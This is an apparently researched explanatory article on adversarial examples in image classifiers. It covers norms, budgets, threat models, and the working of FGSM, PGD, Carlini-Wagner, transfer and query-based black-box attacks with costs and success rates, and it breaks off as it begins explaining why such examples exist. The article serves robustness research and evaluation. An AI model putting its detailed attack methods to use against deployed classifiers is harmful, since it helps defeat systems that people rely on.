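# Adversarial examples in neural networks: the strength of attacks and the cost of defences

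## What is an adversarial example, and how is its size measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Researchers described the effect in deep neural networks at the end of 2013, and over the next six years they found that such inputs are easy to make and that defending against them is difficult. A network that withstands them takes more computation to train, does better with more data and more parameters, and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The size of these effects depends on the strength of the attack, so comparing them requires a way to measure that strength.

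### Classifiers, gradients and three datasets

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of k labels. For a picture, x is a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel if the picture is grey and three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values lie between 0 and 1. A neural network computes f by passing x through layers of arithmetic whose adjustable constants are called weights. The last layer gives a probability for each label.

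A loss is a single number that measures how wrong that output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (the slope of the loss along each weight) and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, many thousands of times.

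Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives one slope per pixel value. Raising the values with a positive slope and lowering those with a negative slope increases the loss, and a large enough change alters the predicted label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Each gradient requires one run forward through the network and one run backward, together called a "gradient pass". Training also consists of gradient passes, so they can measure the computation used by both attackers and defenders.

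Most of the evidence comes from three collections of images. MNIST has 70,000 grey pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and 50,000 more for validation. At a common input size of 299 by 299 pixels, each ImageNet photograph has 268,203 numbers.

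### The discovery

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004 work on getting spam past linear filters by changing a few words, and by 2013 Biggio's group was using gradients to evade malware detectors and neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which set out to study what networks learn rather than how to attack them. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected to see changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

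Their problem reads as follows. Given a picture x and a wrong label l, find the change r that

minimises ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change, m is the number of values in the picture, and the last condition keeps every value within the legal range. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) with L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser. They searched for a value of the constant c at which the network gave the changed picture the label l. For a neural network this method is only approximate, so the change it finds may be larger than the smallest possible one.

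The attack worked on every picture tested, in every network. On AlexNet, the best-known ImageNet network of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps, and the network classified every altered picture in the displayed samples as an ostrich. On six MNIST models, the average distortion that reduced accuracy to zero ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. These figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/784), where x is the original picture and x′ the altered one. Multiplying the MNIST figures by √784 = 28 gives straight-line distances of about 1.6 to 3.9. The lowest figure was for a network with two hidden layers and a test error of 1.6%, and the highest was for a linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on large weights, which got 20% of the unaltered test digits wrong. The model that was hardest to fool was therefore also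 the least accurate, but these two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth of that size reduced it to zero. The damage depends on the direction of the change, and random sampling almost never finds a harmful one.

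The other surprise was that adversarial examples can transfer, which means they fool models they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into halves, trained two networks with different architectures on the first half and one network on the second, and tested each network on the examples made for the others. Examples made for one network fooled the other network trained on the same half 26% of the time, and a network with the same architecture trained on the other half 6% of the time. The 6% rate was only a little higher than the 2 to 3% error rate caused by random noise of the same size. But when they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still caused errors less than 3% of the time. A change slightly larger than the minimum needed to cross one network's boundary often crosses the boundaries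 of other networks too, so an attacker may not need access to the network under attack.

### Norms, budgets and threat models

A norm is a rule for reducing a change r = x′ − x to a single size. Two of them dominate the literature.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |rᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(Σ rᵢ²).

Both belong to the ℓp family, defined by ℓp = (Σ|rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The ℓ0 "norm", which counts how many values changed, is usually grouped with them. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines x′ as a valid adversarial example if its distance from a natural input x is at most ε and the model misclassifies it. This definition assumes that a change within the budget doesn't alter the true class, which is no longer true once the budget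 is so large that people mislabel the pictures too.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from the precision of the data when choosing ε. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that, which is an ℓ∞ condition. The paper's best-known ImageNet example changes each value by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling. For MNIST, the paper allows 0.25, because those pixels are essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits easily. Budgets therefore differ greatly between datasets, and a figure for MNIST cannot be compared directly with one for ImageNet.

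On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. The picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the attacker may move each of them up or down by as many as 8 of the 255 steps. A value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, which is 17 choices. Over the whole picture this makes up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted pictures, all of which look much like the original. The longest change moves every value by the full 8 steps, and its ℓ2 length is

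√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

This is an instance of the general inequality ‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ √d ‖r‖∞ for d values, which *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses to carry results from one norm to the other. The conversion is loose because an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 also allows an attacker to turn one black pixel white (√3 ≈ 1.73), which changes each of its three colour values by 1, far more than the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance that this limit allows also grows with image size, reaching about 16 on a 299 by 299 photograph.

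A norm and a budget are only part of a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the complete model, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs or works from a similar model. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume the attacker has full knowledge. Cryptographers have followed the same rule since the nineteenth century, holding that a method should be safe even if the enemy has read it and that only a small, replaceable key should stay secret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the amount of computation available to the attacker, which matters when attacks are judged by the resources they need.

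A success rate means little without these details. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defence is said to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack that exceeds that ℓ2 limit does not disprove the claim, although the result may still be worth knowing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, likewise warns against comparing success rates across threat models.

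### Two ways to score a model

Researchers report robustness in two ways. The first is the size of the smallest change that fools the model, given as a mean or median over the test inputs, which Szegedy and colleagues measured. The second is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each input by up to a fixed amount. An input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure, so robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right.

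The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. For example, two hypothetical classifiers might both classify all 100 test pictures correctly when there is no attack.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ∞ change that fools it | 2/255 on 40 pictures, 30/255 on 60 | 10/255 on all 100 |
| Mean smallest change | 18.8/255 | 10/255 |
| Median smallest change | 30/255 | 10/255 |
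| Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 | 60% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 12/255 | 60% | 0% |

By mean or median, A is much the stronger model. At a budget of 8/255, B classifies every picture correctly while A gets two in five wrong, but at 12/255 A is ahead again. The scores disagree because A's very sturdy pictures offset its fragile ones in the mean, whereas robust accuracy ignores any sturdiness beyond the budget. A curve of robust accuracy against ε contains both scores, since the area under it equals the mean smallest change (for A, 2 + 0.6 × 28 = 18.8). Biggio and Roli recommend drawing such a curve. They also argue against scoring by the smallest change alone, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the boundary and will use any remaining budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. Most later work reports robust accuracy at one or two fixed budgets, which makes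 comparison simple but leaves out the rest of the curve.

Finding the true smallest change or the true robust accuracy would require searching every permitted picture. For ℓp budgets this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in general, so researchers run an attack instead. If the attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the attack was too weak to find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is.

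### What a defence costs

Defenders pay for robust accuracy in four ways.

- **Computation:** the gradient passes that training takes, usually as a multiple of ordinary training.
- **Clean accuracy:** the percentage points that the defended network loses on unaltered test pictures, against an ordinary network of the same design.
- **Data:** the extra training pictures, with or without labels, that it takes to reach a given robust accuracy.
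- **Model size:** the extra weights, which add to the cost of every later use of the network as well as to the cost of training it.

The four measures are not independent. A gradient pass through a network with ten times the weights takes roughly ten times as much computation, so pass counts are comparable only between networks of similar size. Each measure is also specific to a particular norm, budget and attack.

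### The dispute over small norms

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the most thorough case that small-norm perturbations are the wrong thing to defend against. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to make ℓ∞ budgets standard, co-wrote it.

One objection to ℓp norms is that they match human perception poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is unnoticeable, but it changes nearly every value in the image, so the distance is large in any ℓp norm. Conversely, pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can range from indistinguishable to plainly damaged. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested human subjects and found that no value of p fits their judgements, though 27 of the 32 papers it surveyed used such norms. One proposed replacement, in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020),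 is a distance computed from the internal activations of AlexNet, which correlated at 0.94 with how readily people noticed an attack. However, the 2019 study had rejected a network-based distance, and Gilmer and colleagues had already noted that such a measure would be circular, because it would rely on a neural network to test neural networks.

Rotations show how much a pixel norm can miss. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width, or three pixels on CIFAR-10. Trying every combination on a grid cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93% to 3%, and taking the worst of ten random tries cut it to 20%. Against the grid search, networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks did little better on CIFAR-10, with 6% accuracy, and worse on MNIST, with 1% compared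 with 26% for an ordinary network. A 30-degree rotation is obvious, but people still recognise the object.

Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system whose attacker must make an undetectable change to a picture that someone else has chosen, and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop or re-film them, because their viewers do not mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch, and malware authors can rewrite anything as long as the program still runs. The standard example in the literature is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best MNIST defence of the day, which was built for ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. When an attacker could repaint the background while leaving the digit alone, the defence's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing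 a random line across the digit also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

The paper also describes an attacker who makes even less effort, submitting unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on unmodified pictures. Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors in the paper. He argues that the number of errors matters less to security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and gradient attacks produce errors of this kind.

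Small changes to a picture can still fool a network after the picture is printed and photographed. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. When a one-step attack changed pixel values by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the network got about two thirds of the photographs wrong, compared with a fifth for unaltered pictures that went through the same process. Finer attacks were less effective on photographs. One that cut accuracy to 1% on the digital files left it at 60% on the photographs. The camera pointed almost straight at the page, and according to a review of the field, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method seemed to work only when lighting, distance and angle varied little.

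Later attackers designed their changes to survive being photographed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) optimised the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle over many simulated viewpoints, lighting conditions and printing errors. Of 100 photographs, the network labelled 82 "rifle", 16 as something else that was wrong, and 2 correctly. They balanced visibility against success instead of fixing a budget, and report that a wider range of viewpoints generally needs a larger change. Small budgets can also work in print. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) kept changes within 2 to 16 steps and computed the loss on the network's predictions for the photographs. This often reduced accuracy to zero, but the test used only six images. Attacks can therefore work physically as well as digitally, but physical attacks are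 limited mostly by light, angle and ink, which an ℓp norm does not measure.

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accept much of this. They call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but defend them as a test. A claim of robustness within a stated ε is precise enough for others to refute, unlike a claim that a model is "robust to realistic attacks". They add that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. This holds when the attacker can make any change the norm allows, as someone uploading an image file can. It is less certain when the attacker cannot set each input value at will, as is the case for a malware author or someone who has to print the image.

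They also give reasons to care that have nothing to do with attackers. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, while a deliberate search for the worst case may find it. Gilmer and colleagues accept this sort of motive, but would rather have the work presented as a contribution to machine learning than to security. They wrote that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the ℓp problem as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones, but that this had not yet happened. The rotation results support them. A robust accuracy at 8/255 is thus good evidence about the trade-offs of one exactly specified kind of robustness, but weak evidence about the safety of a system in use.

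Researchers still use these norms despite the criticism. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines an adversarial change by an ℓp budget, and a textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), keeps both norms because they are explicit, while granting that neither models human perception perfectly. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that scores under these norms on RobustBench, the public ranking of defences, have levelled off well short of 100%. It attributes this partly to budgets that treat every direction of change, and every picture, alike.

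## What makes an attack strong, and what does strength cost the attacker?

Researchers call an attack strong for three reasons. The attacker may have a larger budget ε, which permits more pictures to choose from. The attacker may use more computation to search the same set of pictures. Or the attacker may know more about the model. This knowledge can range from only the label the model returns to all of its weights.

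An attack can be strengthened by a larger ε, more computation or more knowledge of the target, and a low robust accuracy means something different in each case. A larger ε makes the test harder, because it adds pictures that the network has to get right. If ε is too large, the test stops making sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey. More computation leaves the test unchanged but allows a better search, which brings the measured robust accuracy down towards the true one. Knowledge determines how the attacker can search. A white-box attacker can compute the target's gradients, while a black-box attacker has no direct access to them.

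### One step: FGSM

The cheapest white-box attack is FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Its single step moves every value of the original picture x by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss L for the correct label y:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. The attack requires one gradient pass. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label instead steps down the slope of the loss for that label.

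Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula by treating the loss as a linear function of the input. Under that assumption, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget increases the loss more. The step is also the best possible for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels. At ε = 0.25, it raised such a classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% in telling handwritten 3s from 7s. For a deeper network the formula is only an approximation, but at the same budget it made one misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

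FGSM's linear approximation fails where the loss is curved. FGSM uses only the slope at the original picture, so if the slope along some pixel changes sign after two brightness steps, FGSM still moves that pixel by the full eight steps allowed.

### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent deals with curvature by recomputing the gradient along the way. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size α, and goes back to the permitted set whenever a step has left it:

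xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) ).

Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps, and the projection Π replaces a picture with the nearest permitted one. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, Π clips each value to within ε of its original and then to the range from 0 to 255. A run of k steps takes k gradient passes. Because the result depends on the starting point, an attacker can repeat the run from R random starts, which takes k × R passes, and only one run needs to succeed.

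Here is one step on a three-pixel grey picture, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The attack has been running for a while, so the current values differ from the originals.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 60 | 250 |
| Permitted range | 92 to 108 | 52 to 68 | 242 to 255 |
| Current value | 107 | 55 | 254 |
| Slope of the loss there | +0.030 | −0.002 | +0.080 |
| After a step of 2 | 109 | 53 | 256 |
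| After projection | 108 | 53 | 255 |

Pixel 1 had overshot the budget by one, and pixel 3 was within the budget but brighter than white. Based on the slopes, the loss should rise by 0.030 × 1 + 0.002 × 2 + 0.080 × 1 = 0.114, about half the 0.224 that the step would have gained without the projection. Pixel 2 moves a full 2 although its slope is forty times smaller than pixel 3's. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this doesn't reduce how far the other pixels can move. If the slope at pixel 2 had been positive at the original picture, FGSM would have moved the pixel to 68 and left it there, whereas PGD has reversed its direction.

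Under the ℓ2 norm, a single budget limits the combined change to all pixels. The attacker therefore steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection scales down every pixel's change by the same factor. A change of (+9, −7, +6) has length 12.9, so with an ℓ2 budget of 8 it becomes (+5.6, −4.3, +3.7).

### The smallest change: Carlini and Wagner's attack

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for a wrong answer inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fixed the wrong answer t and looked for the smallest change that produces it, which is the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed. Their ℓ2 attack searches for the w that

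minimises ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)
and f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The Zᵢ are the logits, the raw scores that the network's last layer converts into probabilities. While any other label scores higher than t, f is positive, and minimising it narrows the gap. With κ = 0, f stops falling once t ties with the highest-scoring other label. After that, only the distance term matters, and it pulls the picture back towards the original. A larger κ requires t to lead by that amount, which makes the mistake more confident. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so x′ stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is, and the attacker never has to clip it.

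The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the picture hardly changes and keeps its label. If it is too large, the optimiser changes the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found c with 20 rounds of binary search, each running 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for a total of 200,000 gradient passes per picture and target label. They ran this many for completeness, but 1,000 steps per round came within 5% of the best result 92% of the time and would reduce the total to 20,000 passes.

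They also compared seven versions of f. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, always succeeded on MNIST, but it required changes about a quarter larger than the logit difference did. The slope of cross-entropy is tiny near a picture that the network classifies confidently and grows very fast further away, so no single value of c works for the whole search.

The gain from the extra passes depends on the norm. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, when the attacker could take the easiest wrong label, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack built for the same norm. Their variant for the ℓ∞ norm had a smaller advantage. With random target labels on ImageNet, FGSM reached the target for 2% of pictures at any budget. A multi-step version of FGSM reached it for 99%, with an average largest change of 0.010, and Carlini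 and Wagner's variant reached it for all of them, with 0.006. On CIFAR-10, the multi-step version needed 0.014 and their variant 0.013. Most of the improvement over FGSM came from taking several steps, and getting the rest took about ten times as long. Even so, no attack in the comparison needed more than a few minutes per picture.

### One network under many attacks

Mądry and colleagues ran a series of attacks on one network at a single budget, ε = 8/255, which separates the effects of computation and knowledge from the effect of ε. The network was a wide residual network (a common design for image classification), adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. In adversarial training, a network learns from PGD examples made against its own current weights.

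| Attack | Source of the gradients | Gradient passes per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 1 | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | the network itself | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | the network itself | 20 | 45.8% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | the network itself | 30 | 46.8% |
| PGD-7 | a copy trained in the same way | 7 | 64.2% |
| PGD-7 | a copy trained normally | 7 | 86.0% |

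The first gradient pass lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points, the next six by another 6 points, and the following thirteen by another 4. But the number of passes is only a rough guide to an attack's strength, since 30 passes with Carlini and Wagner's loss lowered accuracy slightly less than 20 passes with cross-entropy.

At ε = 0.3, the hardened MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 95.6% of digits altered by FGSM. PGD with 40 steps reduced accuracy to 93.2%. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, and to 90.4% with 40 steps from each of 20 random starts. Combining 100 steps with 20 starts took 2,000 gradient passes per digit and reduced accuracy to 89.3%. This attack used 50 times the computation of the 40-step attack and lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 points.

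An undefended network is a far easier target. The same MNIST architecture, trained normally, fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% after a single FGSM step. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, FGSM reduced accuracy to 32.7% and PGD-7 reduced it to 4.1%. The amount of computation an attack needs hardly matters against an ordinary network, and begins to matter only when the network has some real resistance.

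Testing with an attack that takes little computation can still be badly misleading. Mądry and colleagues trained another copy of the wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples instead of PGD ones. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered pictures, compared with 90.3% of unaltered ones and 0.0% of those altered by PGD-7. They attribute this to the narrow range of examples FGSM produces, which let the network learn to recognise the alteration itself. FGSM takes one gradient pass and PGD-7 takes seven, so a tester who skipped the six extra passes would have reported the problem as nearly solved when the network had no robustness at all.

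### How close PGD comes to the best attack

An attack that finds more errors with 2,000 passes than with 40 might find still more with two million. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For any one image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as two random points within the budget would be. The loss dipped between end points but stayed well above its value at a random point. This suggests that there are a great many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so a single run from almost any starting point does about as well as the best of many.

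From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss (a first-order attack) will find much higher peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a system only has to be safe against adversaries with a realistic amount of computing power. They said the experiment's main limit is that it can't rule out a few isolated, much higher peaks that gradients don't lead to.

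The paper's tables show that the clustering has exceptions that matter. Increasing the attack's random starts from one to 20 lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, or 280 of the 10,000 test digits. When a picture lies close to the boundary between two labels, a slightly higher peak in the loss is enough to change the answer.

Later work improved on PGD without overturning the conjecture. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off early, below its maximum, so an attack with more steps looks stronger but isn't. Their Auto-PGD begins with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues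 from the best point so far. On Mądry and colleagues' hardened networks, it reached a higher loss than fixed-step runs with any of seven step sizes.

The gain in robust accuracy was small. Averaged over a large set of defended models, the best fixed-step version left 54.8% with cross-entropy, and Auto-PGD 54.0%. Switching the fixed-step attack to Carlini and Wagner's logit difference had a much larger effect, bringing it to 50.4%. So the choice of what to maximise mattered more than how to climb. The experiment with 100,000 starts could not have shown this, because every run maximised cross-entropy. (Some of these models had defences that make the cross-entropy gradient nearly useless, which widens the gap.)

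*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, limiting each to 2,000 forward and backward runs per picture, or about 1,000 gradient passes. It plotted robust accuracy against ε for each attack and scored how close the curve came to the one produced by using the smallest change any attack had found for each picture. Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, two forms of Auto-PGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%, and ordinary PGD came fourth. FGSM scored 62.9%. One implementation of Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 62.5%, because a limit of 1,000 passes most weakens attacks designed for tens of thousands.

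An attack's implementation affected its results as much as its design did. A widely used library's version of Auto-PGD scored 77.5% in the same test. Cinà and colleagues traced the poor results to the library's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed computation before the attack had tried smaller perturbation budgets. Restarts weaken an attack when computation is limited, though they help when the attacker has computation to spare.

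Attacks that use no gradients are a more independent check on PGD. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) attacked Mądry and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 network using only its predictions. They fooled it on 48.0% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 47.2% for PGD-20. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) used a random search that reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.25% at ε = 0.3, while the best attack then known reduced it to 88.13%. Such different methods would be unlikely to produce such similar results if PGD were missing many adversarial examples.

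But the agreement holds only for the norm that the network was trained for. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST network also stayed quite accurate against ℓ2 changes, even at a budget of 4.5. At a budget of only 2.5, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that PGD left 69.2% accuracy with one start and 36.0% with 100, while a single run of their random search left 2.4%. PGD missed many adversarial examples because the gradients did not lead to them.

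A likely reason is the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues had noticed that training had reduced it to a few filters that ignore every pixel below a certain brightness. Below that threshold the gradient is zero, so an attacker has no direction to follow. The conjecture concerns first-order attacks, which use gradients, so this result doesn't refute it, but it shows that a network can withstand every such attack and still be far from robust.

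### Attacks by transfer

In a transfer attack, an attacker without the target model's weights trains their own model, called a surrogate, and runs PGD on it. This requires no queries to the target, and most of the work is training the surrogate.

The last two rows of the CIFAR-10 table show how much the surrogate's training matters. With the target's own weights, PGD-7 left 50.0% accuracy. A surrogate trained in the same way from a different random start left 64.2%, and a normally trained one left 86.0%, barely below the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Knowing how the defender trained the network therefore lowered accuracy by about 22 points, and having the actual weights lowered it by about 14 more. A normally trained surrogate is enough against an undefended network, and took the wide network's accuracy to zero.

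*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) repeated the comparison on ImageNet, with surrogates and targets drawn from 36 architectures, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and an attack designed to transfer. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1% accuracy when the surrogate was normally trained, but only 13.2% when it was adversarially trained too. This confirms that attacks on adversarially trained targets transfer better from adversarially trained surrogates.

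Awad and colleagues' results for undefended targets disagree with Mądry and colleagues' earlier ones. In the earlier tests, hardened surrogates were nearly useless against these targets, leaving the wide network with 79.7% accuracy. In the newer tests, they worked better than normally trained surrogates, leaving 26.6% accuracy compared with 32.9%. The newer tests used twice the perturbation budget and models that differed much more from one another, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Awad and colleagues conclude that every published robust model also gives attackers a better surrogate. Their evidence is good at 16/255, but Mądry and colleagues' figures suggest that the conclusion may not hold for smaller changes transferred between similar networks.

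### Attacks by queries

The other method is to send the target many slightly different pictures and observe how its outputs change. The naive way to do this is to measure the slope along each value separately, which takes two queries per value, one with the value raised a little and one with it lowered. A 299 by 299 colour photograph has 268,203 values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries.

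Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient from random directions instead. They drew n pictures of random noise, u₁ to uₙ, queried the target on both sides of the current picture along each one, and computed

ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where P is the probability that the target gives to the label the attacker wants and σ is a small constant. Directions that raise the probability count in favour and directions that lower it count against. The estimate ĝ is noisy, but it costs only 2n queries, and its signs are good enough for ordinary PGD steps.

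They adapted the method to services that reveal less. When the service returned only its top label and that label's score, they started with a picture of the desired class and gradually blended in the picture they wanted to disguise, keeping the desired label on top. When it returned no scores, they made a substitute score by adding random noise to the picture many times and counting how often the service still returned the desired label. The table gives their results on ImageNet for random target labels at ε = 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. The last column shows the cost at $2.40 per thousand queries, the rate they quote for one commercial service in 2018.

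| What the target returns | Median queries | Success rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 11,550 | 99.2% | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 49,624 | 93.6% | $119 |
| The top label only | 2.7 million | 90% | $6,480 |

Hiding the scores thus multiplied the attacker's bill by more than 200, but still left nine attacks in ten successful.

The number of queries needed fell quickly over the following year. Moon and colleagues observed that PGD nearly always ends with each value changed by exactly +ε or −ε, so an attacker needs only to choose a sign for each one. They chose signs for large square blocks first and split the blocks into quarters as the search went on. On ImageNet, again at ε = 0.05 and with any wrong label counted as success, their method took 722 queries on average and succeeded 98.5% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues' method took 1,660 queries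 and succeeded 80.3% of the time in the same test.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then reduced the average to 197 queries on a network of the same type. Their search starts with random vertical stripes, recolours one random square at a time, and keeps each change that narrows the correct label's lead. On VGG-16, another standard network, the median was one query, so the random stripes alone made it misclassify at least half of the pictures.

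On an undefended network, a smaller perturbation budget makes little difference to an attacker who has the weights, but an attacker without them needs more queries and fails more often. When Moon and colleagues lowered ε from 0.05 to 0.01, their attack's average rose from 722 to 2,141 queries and its success rate fell to 81.3%, while PGD with full access still succeeded 99.5% of the time in 20 passes.

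On the hardened CIFAR-10 network, the query-based attack slightly outdid PGD-20 but needed 1,261 queries on average, about sixty times the number of gradient passes PGD used. Keeping the weights secret meant that attacking the network took more work, but it did not improve the network's accuracy under attack.

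## Why do adversarial examples exist?

An explanation of adversarial examples must account for why such small changes can alter a network's output and why the examples transfer between networks. The four main explanations attribute them to the near-linear response of networks, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, fragile patterns in the training data, or the limits of computation. All four may be partly true, but they differ on whether a defence must have large drawbacks.

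### Linearity

Researchers first guessed that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, or from overfitting, which means learning quirks specific to the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

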